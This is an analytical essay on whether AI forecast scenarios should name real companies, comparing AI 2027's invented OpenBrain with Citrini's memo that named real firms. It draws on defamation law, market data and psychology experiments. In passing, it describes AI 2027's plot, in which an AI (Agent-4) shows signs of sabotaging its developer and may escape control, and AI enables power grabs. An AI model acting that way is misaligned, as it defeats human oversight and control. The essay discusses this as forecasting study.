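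AI 2027 describes a company, OpenBrain, whose research becomes very profitable. By October 2027, it has revenue of $191 billion a year and is worth $8 trillion. Gyges says that if they worked at OpenAI and had to persuade investors who would believe anything, they "would just read AI 2027 out loud to them". OpenBrain's long lead also helps the pitch, because it gives investors a reason to choose the company over its competitors, and a lead of a few months is very hard for an outsider to disprove.

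Gyges also objects, with some exaggeration, that every American competitor disappears from the story. Several rivals release models as good as Agent-0 or better in early 2026, and later that year they seem to be catching up again before OpenBrain pulls ahead. But they have no names, leaders or plans that a reader could follow. If readers think OpenBrain is OpenAI, they will also think that Google, Anthropic and the other rivals lose. An invented name can therefore be unfair to the companies that readers don't identify with the leader.

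Veld's later scenario reduces this problem by giving OpenBrain two close American rivals. Readers can still take OpenBrain for OpenAI, but the story no longer implies that OpenAI is far ahead of everyone else.

Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called the charge of bias towards OpenAI "completely ridiculous". In a comment that Gyges reproduces in *AI 2027 Response Followup*, Nanda points out that most of the main authors never worked at OpenAI or any other company building AGI. Kokotajlo did work at OpenAI, but Nanda remembers him holding broadly similar views before he joined, and he later risked his equity to keep his freedom to speak.

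Gyges accepts that nobody paid for the story and that Kokotajlo is not deliberately promoting his former employer. The followup argues instead that Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI among people trying to figure out how it could win, and that this shaped which facts and arguments he saw. Many people had imagined self-improving AI, so Gyges finds it suspicious that AI 2027 follows a path so close to OpenAI's strategy and resolves one uncertain question after another the way OpenAI would prefer.

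Many of those answers would suit OpenAI's rivals just as well. Anthropic and Google also benefit if test scores predict useful work, more computing power keeps producing better models, and companies will pay heavily for AI agents. Only a few choices favour OpenAI over them, chiefly the large lead, the transfer of rivals' computing power in the slowdown ending, and a name that begins with "Open". Gyges makes a reasonable case that AI 2027 reflects the AI industry's beliefs about itself, but a weaker one that it reflects OpenAI's in particular.

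AI 2027 grants in a note that it is tempting to dismiss the forecast as hype, but denies any wish to create hype. Promotion also seems an unlikely aim for a scenario in which the customers and investors die. Gyges answers that nobody can describe a technology as dangerous without also making it sound valuable. If so, the same scenes bring a stand-in company both blame and credit. A reader who learns that OpenBrain's AI could overthrow governments also learns that OpenBrain has built the most powerful product in history.

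Another commenter in that discussion suggests separating the origin of the predictions from their effects. If someone with no connection to OpenAI had written the same story, it would have helped or harmed the company in the same way. Kokotajlo's career might explain why OpenBrain looks like OpenAI, but he could be impartial and still give OpenAI credit it hasn't earned.

Gyges also thinks the invented name lets the authors make accusations too quietly. AI 2027 discusses how a few people in charge of a company could use its AI to seize power. Gyges takes this as a hint that the authors suspect OpenAI of wanting some kind of dictatorship, and argues that if they do, they have a duty to say so clearly and make it the main point. S.K. replies that two expandable sections of AI 2027 cover power grabs and who would rule the future. Those sections show the authors took the danger seriously, but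 Gyges was asking whom they suspect. OpenAI can't easily defend itself against a hint about OpenBrain, and readers can't check the evidence for an accusation that nobody has openly made.

### Defamation by fiction

Whether readers recognise a real organisation behind an invented name also matters in American defamation law. A company that sues must show that the statement was "of and concerning" it, meaning that people would reasonably understand the statement to be about that company. A company can meet this test even if the writer changed its name.

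The best-known example is *Bindrim v. Mitchell*, which a California appeals court decided in 1979. Paul Bindrim was a psychologist who ran group therapy sessions for naked participants. The novelist Gwen Davis Mitchell attended one after signing a promise not to write about it. She then published *Touching*, a novel in which a psychiatrist called Simon Herford runs similar sessions and is crude and abusive towards his patients. Herford had a different name, appearance and profession, but witnesses recognised him as Bindrim. Bindrim also had tapes of the real session to compare with the book. The court upheld the finding of libel because a reasonable reader could take Herford to be Bindrim and believe that Bindrim behaved as the novel described.

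Critics of the decision, including a dissenting judge, argued that it uses the similarities between a character and a real person to prove who the character is, then treats whatever the novelist made up as a false statement about that person. The same reasoning could apply to a scenario writer who copies a company's products, jargon and finances but invents its crimes.

The future setting gives scenario writers much more protection from defamation claims than the invented name does. The Supreme Court held in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990) that a media defendant can't be liable for a statement on a matter of public concern unless the statement can be proved false. Nobody could have proved in April 2025 that OpenAI would not hide a dangerous model in 2027. Readers also know that events dated two years ahead haven't happened. In *Pring v. Penthouse* (1982), a federal appeals court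 overturned a jury verdict for a former Miss Wyoming because the magazine story she sued over was too fantastic for anyone to reasonably take as fact.

A prediction loses some of that protection if it implies something about the present. "OpenAI will lose its model to Chinese spies in 2027" is a guess about the future, but "Chinese spies have worked at OpenAI for years" is a factual claim that a court could examine. Even then, a company as prominent as OpenAI would probably count as a public figure, so it would have to prove that whoever made the claim knew it was false or seriously doubted it.

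Legal danger is therefore a fairly weak reason to invent a company, and AI 2027 does not give it as the reason for inventing one. No AI company is publicly known to have sued over a scenario forecast or complained about how one portrayed it. A company might stay silent even if it thought its portrayal was unfair, since a lawsuit would bring the scenario more readers. A company that sued over an invented stand-in would also have to persuade the court that people recognise it in the story's reckless firm.

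## What happened when scenarios named real companies

Investors reacted within a day to Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which put more than two dozen real companies into an imagined economic collapse. Citrini, an investment research publication run by James van Geelen, published the scenario on Sunday, 22 February 2026, as a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. The technology investor Alap Shah helped develop it.

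By that date in the story, US unemployment is 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38% since October 2026. Companies have replaced office workers with AI and spent part of the savings on more AI, which lets them replace more workers. Laid-off workers spend less, so other companies' profits shrink, and those companies turn to AI as well.

The memo's preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction" and gives no probability. Citrini therefore claimed less than Kokotajlo and colleagues, who wanted AI 2027 to be accurate. But the body reads like a report of past events, with invented headlines from Bloomberg, Reuters and the *Financial Times* and an invented quotation from Kevin Warsh, speaking as chair of the Federal Reserve at an emergency meeting in November 2027. Anyone who saw only an extract from the body would have missed the disclaimer in the preface.

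### What the memo imagined for each company

Smaller software suppliers such as Zapier and Asana are struggling by the summer of 2026, because customers can use AI to build their own versions. Investors expect ServiceNow, whose software helps large companies run their office work, to be safer. But it charges per user, so customers that cut 15% of their staff also cancel 15% of their licences. In October 2026, it reports that growth in new contracts has slowed from 23% to 14%. It then cuts 15% of its own workforce, and its shares fall 18%.

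In Citrini's scenario, DoorDash is the "poster child" for businesses that depend on habit. People open the app because it is already on their phones. An AI agent has no such habit, so it compares DoorDash with Uber Eats, the restaurant's own website and twenty new delivery services that programmers have built cheaply with AI. This competition shrinks DoorDash's profit margin to almost nothing.

The agents also avoid the 2–3% fee on card payments by using stablecoins, digital currencies designed to hold a steady value. Mastercard's shares fall 9% the day after it reports slower growth in April 2027. Visa's shares fall too, but recover some of the loss because analysts think it is better prepared for stablecoins. American Express is hit hardest because it loses fees while its white-collar customers lose their jobs. Shares in Synchrony, Capital One and Discover each fall more than 10%.

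Citrini (2026) gives the most financial detail about Zendesk, a customer-service software company that private-equity firms bought in 2022 for $10.2 billion. In the story, Zendesk breaks the terms of its $5 billion loan in September 2027, and the loan's value drops to 58 cents on the dollar. Blackstone led the group of lenders, which included Apollo. Apollo's shares later lose 22% in two days, after the rating agency Moody's becomes doubtful about a life insurer Apollo owns.

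Some real companies prosper. Nvidia keeps reporting record revenue, and the chipmaker TSMC runs its factories at over 95% of capacity. OpenAI and Anthropic supply the coding tools that start the crisis, but Citrini treats the tools as interchangeable and doesn't predict which company will do better.

### Monday, 23 February 2026

The table compares the story with what happened on the next trading day.

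| Company | In the memo | Shares on 23 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | Falls 18% after poor results | Fell |
| DoorDash | Loses almost all its profit margin | Down more than 8% |
| Mastercard | Falls 9% in a day | Down 6.3% |
| Visa | Falls, then partly recovers | Down 4.4% |
| American Express | Suffers most among card companies | Down about 8% |
| Capital One | Falls more than 10% over some weeks | Down about 8% |
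| Blackstone | Leads the loan to Zendesk | Down more than 8% |
| IBM | Does not appear | Down 13.2% |

The figures for the four card companies come from Jaupi's *Credit Card Stocks Fall After Citrini AI Report*, which took them from a post on X. TheStreet Pro reported the falls at DoorDash and Blackstone, and put American Express slightly lower than Jaupi did.

IBM fell furthest, for a different reason. On Monday, Anthropic announced that its Claude Code tool could help modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that many banks and governments still use on IBM computers. Reuters' *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000* (2026) linked the fall to that announcement. According to The Edge Singapore, the selling began with Citrini's memo, before Anthropic's post.

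Investors also had tariffs to worry about. The Supreme Court had rejected some of President Trump's tariffs the week before, and he responded by raising a global tariff to 15%. The European Parliament then paused its approval of a trade deal with the United States. Alarcon (2026), in *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil*, blamed both trade policy and fear of AI for the day's losses, including a 0.9% fall in the S&P 500.

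Shah said the reaction was "definitely larger than we expected" in an interview quoted by Financial Express. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

Other financial writers disputed the economics. The Kobeissi Letter, a markets newsletter, argued that Citrini had overstated the danger to payment companies. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, also published a rebuttal. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, the firm considered ignorance of basic macroeconomics the real crisis.

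### How much the names contributed

Invezz, a financial news site, attributed the price falls to the mention of established companies, which it said was too vivid for investors to ignore. That is possible, but we can't tell from the price falls whether investors reacted to the names or to the argument, because Citrini published them together.

The memo as a whole probably moved some prices. Citrini had just published a reason to sell shares in card companies and delivery apps, and neither tariffs nor COBOL obviously explains why those shares did so much worse than the market. If you subtract the market's fall of about one percentage point, Visa was still down more than 3% and Mastercard more than 5%.

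But investors who found that reason convincing could have acted on it even if no company had been named. If Citrini had written only that AI agents would avoid "the big card networks", investors would still have thought of Visa and Mastercard.

Being named could matter more for ServiceNow, since Citrini picked it from many software companies that charge by the number of users. A fair test would compare ServiceNow's fall with those of similar companies the memo didn't name, but the available figures are only enough for a rough check. TheStreet Pro listed DocuSign and Zscaler among the software companies that fell most, and neither appears in Citrini's account of the software crash, so investors were evidently selling software companies whether or not the memo named them.

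Share prices had also started falling before the memo came out. According to Choe (2026), in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*, the S&P 500 lost 1.6% on 12 February, more than on the day after the memo, as investors sold shares in companies that AI might harm. A day earlier, Citrini had written about the falling prices of software companies, saying that "the threat of a threat was enough to reprice them". Financial Express reported that a fund of software shares fell 4.8% on the Monday after the memo, bringing its loss since September to roughly 35%. The fund must therefore have lost about 32% before anyone could trade on the memo.

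In those weeks, investors reacted strongly to almost any news about AI. Fortune (2026) described Wall Street as panicking at every report of AI "learning a new trick". The same memo, naming the same companies, might have had much less effect in a calmer month.

### Earlier forecasts with real names

Kokotajlo used real companies in his 2021 scenario, before he and his colleagues invented OpenBrain. OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind, which were already leading AI developers, all have the same modest success in the scenario, and none wins the race or causes a disaster.

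The company names in *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) may be so uncontroversial because of how Kokotajlo wrote it. He objected that most authors choose an ending and then arrange the story to reach it. He instead wrote a history of 2022, assumed that it had happened, wrote 2023, and so on. This let him begin with the real companies of 2021 without deciding what would become of them.

Several of the scenario's best-known claims don't depend on a company. Kokotajlo expected AI to play the board game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander notes that this happened in late 2022. Meta built the AI, called Cicero, but the prediction would have been just as accurate if Google had built it.

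Kokotajlo meant to continue *What 2026 looks like* until it ended in extinction, utopia or something else, but he posted only the years up to 2026. *AI 2027* goes further, and when its plot called for one company to build an AI that might kill everyone, he and his co-authors gave the company an invented name.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used real names differently in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long series of essays. He argued that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" and that the US government would end up running the effort to build superintelligence. The essays are more an argument than a story, though they predict a sequence of events with rough dates.

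Aschenbrenner mostly named companies when he discussed the present or recent past. He cited OpenAI's reported revenue and Nvidia's sales to show how fast the industry was growing. He also criticised Google DeepMind's security, which was at the lowest level of the company's own published scale. When he wrote about the future, he usually referred to "the labs" as a group. He asked when a big technology company would earn $100 billion a year from AI, and gave Google, Microsoft and Meta as examples without choosing between them.

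Kokotajlo and colleagues said they invented OpenBrain to avoid singling out one company. Listing several real companies also avoids this, but only works when they can all have the same future, so it would not suit a story in which one company hides a dangerous model and its rivals don't.

### Why investors reacted differently

Neither forecast is known to have caused a fall in share prices like the one in February 2026. One reason is that OpenAI and Anthropic were private, so the public could not trade their shares. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were publicly traded, but a reader who believed Aschenbrenner would have expected them to sell more AI services and chips. Citrini, by contrast, named public companies and predicted that AI would ruin their business.

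Citrini also tied losses to named companies. In its scenario, Mastercard reports slower growth on 29 April 2027 and its shares fall 9% the next day. Investors had nothing this specific to act on in Kokotajlo's scenario, where four companies own similar models, or in Aschenbrenner's essays, where "the labs" face a shared danger.

The three works differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered most. Kokotajlo posted his scenario on a specialist forum more than a year before ChatGPT came out, when few investors worried about AI. Citrini wrote for investors in the middle of a sell-off. Even if Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario had predicted the collapse of Mastercard, investors might not have sold their shares.

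Being named in a scenario can also harm a private company. Zendesk had no public shares on 23 February, but customers who read about its imagined default might have hesitated to renew their contracts, and employees might have looked for other jobs. Such harms are harder to measure than a fall in share price, but they may matter more.

### What the authors gained and lost

Real names made Citrini's argument easier to understand. "Habitual intermediation", Citrini's term for a business that profits from customers' habits, is hard to picture without an example like DoorDash. The names also suited Citrini's subscribers, who want to know which investments to make. The memo prints ticker symbols beside DoorDash and American Express.

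The names probably helped the memo spread among investors, but a writer can attract a huge audience without predicting the ruin of particular companies. Earlier that month, the AI executive Matt Shumer warned office workers about AI in an essay viewed 85 million times on X, according to Fortune (2026). AI 2027 also reached a large audience, though its main company was invented.

Readers can check claims about real companies against those companies' own reports. ServiceNow usually publishes its third-quarter results in late October, so readers will soon be able to check Citrini's figures for October 2026. They can already see one mistake that using an invented bank would have hidden. The scenario has Discover's shares falling in 2027, but Capital One bought Discover in May 2025, so Discover no longer has shares of its own.

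In April, Citrini wrote that its hypothetical scenarios sometimes brought death threats, "only semi-credible ones", though it did not say which scenario had provoked them. The label in the memo's preface did not stop investors from treating an imagined loss as a reason to sell.

Most of the financial cost fell on shareholders who had no part in writing the story. If the memo lowered share prices, it may also have made the events it described very slightly more likely. In the story, companies whose shares have fallen 40–60% come under pressure from their boards, cut staff and buy more AI. A fall of 4–8% in a day creates far less pressure, but in the same direction. A story about an invented card company could still frighten investors away from the whole industry, though it would give them less reason to sell Mastercard in particular.

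## How names affect a forecast's credibility

A forecast's credibility can mean how probable it is or how probable it seems to readers. Naming a real company or country usually makes a forecast less probable, but it can make it seem more probable.

### A real name adds a condition

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that thieves will steal the leading AI lab's best model next year, and a 40% chance that Company A will be the leading lab. If the risk of theft is the same whoever leads, the chance that Company A leads and has its model stolen is 40% of 20%, or 8%. The forecast that names Company A is less likely to come true because it is false if the thieves rob a different leader.

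The risk might depend on who leads. If Company A has poor security, the forecaster might put the risk at 30% when it leads, which makes the named version 12% likely. But the named version can never be more likely than the 20% chance that the leading lab loses its model, because it is one of the ways that can happen. Under the conjunction rule of probability, two things together can't be more probable than either alone.

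| Claim | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The leading lab loses its model | Assumed | 20% |
| Company A leads and loses its model, with the same risk as any leader | 40% × 20% | 8% |
| Company A leads and loses its model, with a higher risk than other leaders | 40% × 30% | 12% |
| Company A leads and loses its model to spies working for Company B, which has a 50% chance of being the thief | 40% × 20% × 50% | 4% |
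| The leading lab loses its model, and the top chipmaker, which has a 95% chance of staying on top, is still the same company | 20% × 95% | 19% |

Naming a company in a forecast doesn't always add the condition that the company is in the lead. "Company A will lose its best model" could come true even if Company A is in third place. If Company A has a 40% chance of leading, and its risk of losing the model is 20% when it leads and 10% when it doesn't, the total risk is 14%. In most scenarios, though, the plot depends on the named company being ahead, so the name does add that condition.

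As the last row of the table shows, AI 2027 could name Nvidia and TSMC while barely lowering the story's probability, because both companies dominated their markets in 2025. Naming the leading AI developer would have lowered it much more.

An invented name avoids that reduction in probability, but every other detail about the company still makes the scenario less likely. For the scenario to be right, the company it calls OpenBrain must be three to nine months ahead, lose a model to China and find signs of sabotage in its own AI. In the example above, naming Company A divides the probability by 2.5, while adding five independent details, each with a 50% chance of being right, divides it by 32. The name is therefore a fairly small part of what makes a detailed scenario improbable, and readers who decide that OpenBrain is OpenAI add back the condition that the invented name removed.

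### Why extra details can be convincing

People often judge a detailed story to be more probable than one part of it, as Tversky and Kahneman showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In July 1982, they questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

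They found the same pattern among 245 students in Canada. The students gave a 2.2% chance to a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and a 3.1% chance to a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood.

Each person in these experiments saw only one of the two statements. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* argues that this rules out people having taken "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion". It also suggests counting the details that your favourite futurist adds to a prediction.

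But because the groups were separate, a more charitable explanation is possible. The mention of Poland may have reminded people of a cause they would otherwise have overlooked, and it is reasonable to raise an estimate after learning of a new way for something to happen. Readers can learn from a scenario in the same way. Someone who had never thought about spies inside AI companies should probably think theft is more likely after reading AI 2027.

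That explanation doesn't work when the same person compares both versions. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known experiment, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. When asked which was more probable, 85% chose "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" over "bank teller". When the researchers described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost nobody made this mistake. The detail about feminism was persuasive because it fitted the longer description of Linda.

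Tversky and Kahneman's explanation suggests that a real name will make a story more believable when the company's reputation fits the plot, though they didn't test company names. Readers who remember OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements may find "OpenAI pressures its staff to keep quiet" more believable than the same claim about "the leading lab". A name that doesn't fit could make the story less believable. Bill, another character in the experiments, was described as unimaginative and lifeless, and people rated "bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby" as less probable than either half alone.

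An invented company has no reputation at first, but the writer can give it one. By the time OpenBrain's executives play down the evidence against Agent-4, readers have already seen the company keep Agent-2 from the public and dismiss doubts about its safety methods. This earlier behaviour makes the executives' decision feel natural, much as Linda's description makes it seem likely that she is a feminist bank teller.

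Stating a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman described a secretive businessman, Mr. P., who was under police investigation. In one group, 23% thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. In another group, where the statement said he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did. The second statement excludes killings for revenge or in self-defence, so it can't be more probable than the first. AI 2027 gives OpenBrain's executives a similar motive when they continue with Agent-4 because China is two months behind.

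Another experiment suggests that naming a company, rather than leaving it anonymous, may make a forecast seem more probable. Among 115 students, 58% mistakenly thought it more probable that a certain Mr. F. had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. In a second version, Mr. F. had the heart attack and an unrelated Mr. G. was over 55, and only 29% made the mistake. Details seem to support each other more when they belong to the same person. If this is also true of companies, a theft, a cover-up and a breakthrough will seem more probable when they all happen to OpenBrain than when they happen to "one lab", "a competitor" and "another developer". A single named company could have this effect whether its name is real or invented.

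Readers can to some extent avoid the mistake of judging a more detailed statement more probable. When students bet on one of two statements about Linda for a $10 prize, 56% still chose the less probable one. On a rating scale, 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the same mistake. People do much better when they estimate numbers of cases instead of probabilities. A reader of AI 2027 could therefore imagine 100 possible futures, count those in which thieves rob the leading lab, and then count how many of those have OpenAI as the leading lab.

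Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that something could happen, but "highly misleading" as the main way of judging its probability. Besides the effect of added detail, they warned that scenarios favour outcomes that follow from a chain of likely steps over equally probable outcomes that could come about in many unlikely ways. AI progress could stall because of a war, a new law, a shortage of chips or a disappointing training run. None of these makes as good a story as OpenBrain's rise, so readers may underestimate their combined probability.

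### What readers fill in for themselves

Political scientists often ask people how they would react to an imaginary country or politician, so they have studied what readers assume about them. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) describes an experiment in which 3,080 Americans read a short story about an unnamed country that would have a nuclear bomb within six months. Some read that it was a democracy and others that it was not. The researchers asked them whether the United States should attack the country and what they believed about ten other things, including its region, wealth, religion and trade.

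The simplest version of the story left out details such as the country's wealth, religion and alliances, so people filled them in from the real world. Those who read that the country was a democracy were more likely than the other group to think it was rich, mostly white and Christian, and an American ally. The two groups' beliefs differed significantly on all ten questions.

Dafoe and colleagues then tried to prevent these assumptions by telling some participants that the situation was general and not about a specific country in the news, but this made little difference. AI 2027 similarly states that OpenBrain is a fictional company. If readers treat companies as they treat countries, this note won't stop them from using what they know about OpenAI to fill in details the scenario leaves out.

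More detail helped only with the subjects it covered. When the story described the country's trade and alliances, the two groups agreed more about these but still disagreed about its religion and region. Similarly, AI 2027 specifies how much computing power OpenBrain has, but readers still have to guess what its chief executive is like or how its board works.

The most successful version of the story let luck decide the country's form of government. A gunman shot at the president of a fragile democracy, and either the president survived and democracy continued, or the president died and the army took over. Because chance decided the outcome, readers could infer little from it about the country's wealth or religion. A scenario writer could likewise let an accident, such as a fire in a data centre, decide which of several similar labs takes the lead. Readers would then have less reason to assume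 that the leading lab was especially reckless or talented.

Even a made-up person's name can carry information. In one experiment, people read about a welfare applicant with a first name such as Emily or Latoya, and the name alone changed what they believed about the applicant's background. The name "OpenBrain", which resembles OpenAI, probably also affects what readers believe about the invented company.

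A real name can settle some of these guesses. Dafoe and colleagues mention a related experiment in which naming the country as Iran reduced but didn't remove differences in what people believed about its government. They expect a name to help less when people know little about the country. By the same logic, "OpenAI" would give American readers a more definite picture than "DeepSeek", and a real name would help least with a company few people have heard of.

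It is less clear that these assumptions change people's conclusions. In every version of the nuclear story, people were less willing to attack a democracy. Readers might likewise disagree about what kind of company OpenBrain is and still agree that an AI race is dangerous.

### Syria, Malaguay and Stephen Smith

*Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, by Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues, contains the most direct comparison of real and invented actors. In one experiment, 4,462 Americans read a report about an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons lab that the United States could destroy with either a nuclear or a conventional strike. The nuclear strike always had a 90% chance of success, while the conventional strike had a 90% chance in some versions of the report and a 45% chance in others.

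The researchers also varied the country where the lab was: Syria, which suited the story; Bolivia, which didn't; an invented country called Malaguay; or an unnamed country. (The wording in the appendix to the group's book, *Abstraction in Experimental Design* (2022), has Ecuador instead of Bolivia.) People were more willing to use nuclear weapons when the conventional strike was less likely to work, and this effect did not differ significantly in size between the countries.

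This finding is surprising because Brutger and colleagues had expected people to take a story less seriously if the country seemed wrong for it. It suggests that writers can invent a country without weakening their argument, and perhaps that a poorly chosen real country weakens it less than they might fear.

In the second experiment, the researchers asked 4,039 Americans about a policy to protect "Dreamers", immigrants whose parents brought them to the United States as children. Some people read that a politician from the opposing party supported it. The politician was either Donald Trump or Joe Biden, a little-known senator, or a fictional politician called Stephen Smith. These people were more likely to oppose the policy, and the effect was slightly larger when the politician was Trump or Biden. The little-known senators did not have significantly more influence than Smith, so fame seems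 to have mattered more than being real.

Brutger and colleagues think this happened because people already had strong opinions about Trump and Biden, so an endorsement from either gave them more information about the policy. The same theory predicts that people are slower to change their minds about someone they have strong opinions about, though the experiment didn't test this. In the case of AI, the theory implies that a story in which OpenAI hides a dangerous model could change readers' views on regulation more than a story about OpenBrain, but could change their views of OpenAI less than one might expect. Naming a little-known real start-up would have no advantage over inventing one.

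In the book, which reports further experiments, Brutger and colleagues likewise conclude that an actor's prominence matters only "in specific situations". They also found that telling people a situation was hypothetical made no real difference. This fits the reaction to Citrini's memo, whose disclaimer didn't stop investors from selling, though they also had other reasons to sell.

In the nuclear experiment, and in another with 4,491 people about a trade deal, extra detail in a story reduced the effect of the main fact and made people less likely to remember it. In the trade experiment, this happened mainly when the detail was relevant to the decision, and irrelevant detail had no significant effect. These results are compatible with Tversky and Kahneman's work, which measured how probable a story seemed rather than how strongly one fact in it influenced people. A long scenario's details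 could make it seem more likely while its readers forget its most important warning, such as AI 2027's note that its authors' median forecasts were later than 2027.

Both groups of researchers tested stories about politics and mostly measured support for policies. Neither tested AI forecasts or asked how likely people thought the events were. A closer test would give readers the same passage from AI 2027, with the company randomly called OpenBrain, OpenAI, the name of an obscure real start-up, or just "the leading lab". Readers would estimate how likely the events are, then say which company they had pictured. The second answer would show whether any advantage of the name "OpenBrain" disappeared among readers who took it to mean OpenAI.

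### The charge that scenarios are fiction dressed up as analysis

Some critics think AI 2027 seems more credible than it should. The newsletter article *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast* complains that "speculative fiction is dressed up as rigorous analysis". It argues that the scenario's graphs, equations and technical appendices give readers an impression of scientific rigour that the methods don't justify, but it doesn't object to the invented companies.

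The article also quotes Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, who called AI 2027 "undeniably vivid" and said that its narrative flourishes reminded him of a thriller. He identified eight conditions that the story needs and gave each a 5% chance, which he considered generous. Multiplying them gives a probability of about one in 26 billion.

Marcus is right that a long chain of conditions is improbable, but his figure treats the conditions as independent. Many of the events in AI 2027 make later ones more likely. If AI systems become better than people at AI research, for example, faster progress is no longer unlikely. If the first condition has a 5% chance and each of the other seven has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all eight is about 0.04%, ten million times his figure. That is still very small, but an equally detailed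 story in which AI progress is slow would also be very unlikely.

The calculation is also weak evidence about the effect of names. If OpenBrain were called OpenAI, Marcus would have to multiply by the chance that OpenAI leads, which would lower his total. His eight conditions would remain if the company were called "the leading lab". At least as the article reports it, he objects to the amount of narrative detail and the lack of probabilities.

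*The rise of the futurists*, published by the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, raises a broader concern about the use of fiction in policymaking. It uses "futurethink" to mean predicting how AI and other new technologies will affect security through fictional scenarios. People who do this often stop asking how probable an outcome is, and instead imagine unexpected outcomes and concentrate on their effects. According to Brookings, this avoids some mistakes people make with probabilities but is still open to many biases and needs careful use. The warning would apply equally to a story about OpenBrain, OpenAI or an unnamed company.

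The critic SE Gyges, who thinks AI 2027 reads like a pitch to OpenAI's investors, is unusual in objecting to the invented name itself. Using a real name would address part of that complaint, but not the objections from Marcus or Brookings.

Kokotajlo and colleagues gave separate probability estimates, so they can answer the charge that they ignored probability. Brookings's warning applies better to Citrini's memo, which came with no such estimates. According to the newsletter article, members of the AI 2027 team later pushed their median estimates back by 1.5 years in response to criticism. They still gave a 25–40% chance that superhuman coders would arrive by the end of 2027.

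The article criticizes the scenario's authors for first describing it as "roughly our median guess" and later as an 80th percentile version of a fast scenario, and takes the change as a sign that their confidence is too flexible. Forecasters should change their forecasts in response to good arguments, but readers need to know which description applied when the story was written. The invented names don't help readers work this out, because OpenBrain's story reads the same whether its authors think it is typical or unusually fast.

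AI 2027 also defends its use of narrative, comparing it to the US military's practice of gaming out a conflict over Taiwan. It argues that describing the whole picture helps people notice questions they had missed, and sometimes realise that a possibility is more or less likely than they had thought. Tversky and Kahneman would accept the first benefit, since they also valued scenarios as an aid to the imagination. But they warned against using scenarios to judge likelihood, because a good story about a possibility can be enough to make it seem more likely.

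Separate forecasts are the best protection against this, since a reader can examine them without thinking about OpenBrain. But they have to be sound, and the newsletter article's most technical criticism is of one of them. It cites the blogger Titotal, who objected that the model behind AI 2027's timeline assumes without justification that each doubling of AI's abilities takes 10% less time than the last, and doesn't allow for uncertainty in that figure. Changing the figure from 10% to 5% would double the total time needed for an infinite number of doublings, from ten times the length of the first doubling to twenty.

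## What one invented company hides from a planner

People who plan for AI, such as officials and safety teams, want to know what a leading company would be tempted to do. An invented company keeps readers' attention on that question. If the story had OpenAI keep Agent-4 running, readers might argue instead about whether OpenAI's current leaders would do that.

An invented company may also make it easier for people from competing companies to talk. An Anthropic employee can say that OpenBrain should have stopped sooner without accusing anyone at OpenAI, and an OpenAI employee can agree without criticising their employer. This is plausible, but no one appears to have tested it.

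### Testing a policy by writing its story

In October 2025, Joshua Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo argued in the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* that many AI policies prove unworkable when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they succeed. The writer has to keep asking what happens next and whether every actor is acting in its own best interest. The writer can have actors behave irrationally, but has to explain why.

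Turner and Kokotajlo quote Gwern Branwen, who asked what the United States would do after beating China to AGI. If it had a year before China caught up, it could hack Chinese AI projects, seek approval for air strikes, license its AI to China or just enjoy the economic growth. Someone who only says "win the race" hasn't chosen among these options.

Turner and Kokotajlo found a gap in their own plans in the same way. While writing a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause before either has a superhuman coder, they noticed that each country would struggle to check whether the other was complying, because much of the technology for checking didn't exist. They added to the scenario a crash programme to develop it, and the discovery also changed their real policy priorities.

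Those examples don't involve company names, but Turner and Kokotajlo use OpenBrain to test a proposal about legal liability. Under strict liability, a developer must pay for the harm its AI causes even if the developer was careful. In their example, OpenBrain must choose between keeping Agent-4, which may escape its control, and giving up its lead to DeepCent. A liability law from 2026 might have prevented some risky product launches, but it doesn't help resolve this choice.

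The dilemma would be the same if OpenBrain were called OpenAI or "the leading lab". The kind of company matters more in the years beforehand, when liability law is supposed to make developers careful. The threat of huge damages should worry Google's parent company, Alphabet, more than a young company, because Alphabet has other profitable businesses to lose. A developer can't pay more than it has, and the young company would go bankrupt long before it had paid in full. To judge how well liability would work, an official needs to know what kind of company is in the lead, but not necessarily its name.

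Turner and Kokotajlo accept that liability may be useful in other futures, such as one where the main danger is people misusing AI, or as a modest part of a larger set of policies. They also warn that a scenario doesn't show which details its conclusion depends on, so readers may argue about trivial ones or rely too much on a single story. In the liability example, the conclusion depends on OpenBrain's lead. If another American company were one month behind, shutting down Agent-4 would give the lead to that company instead of China.

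### Two objections to OpenBrain

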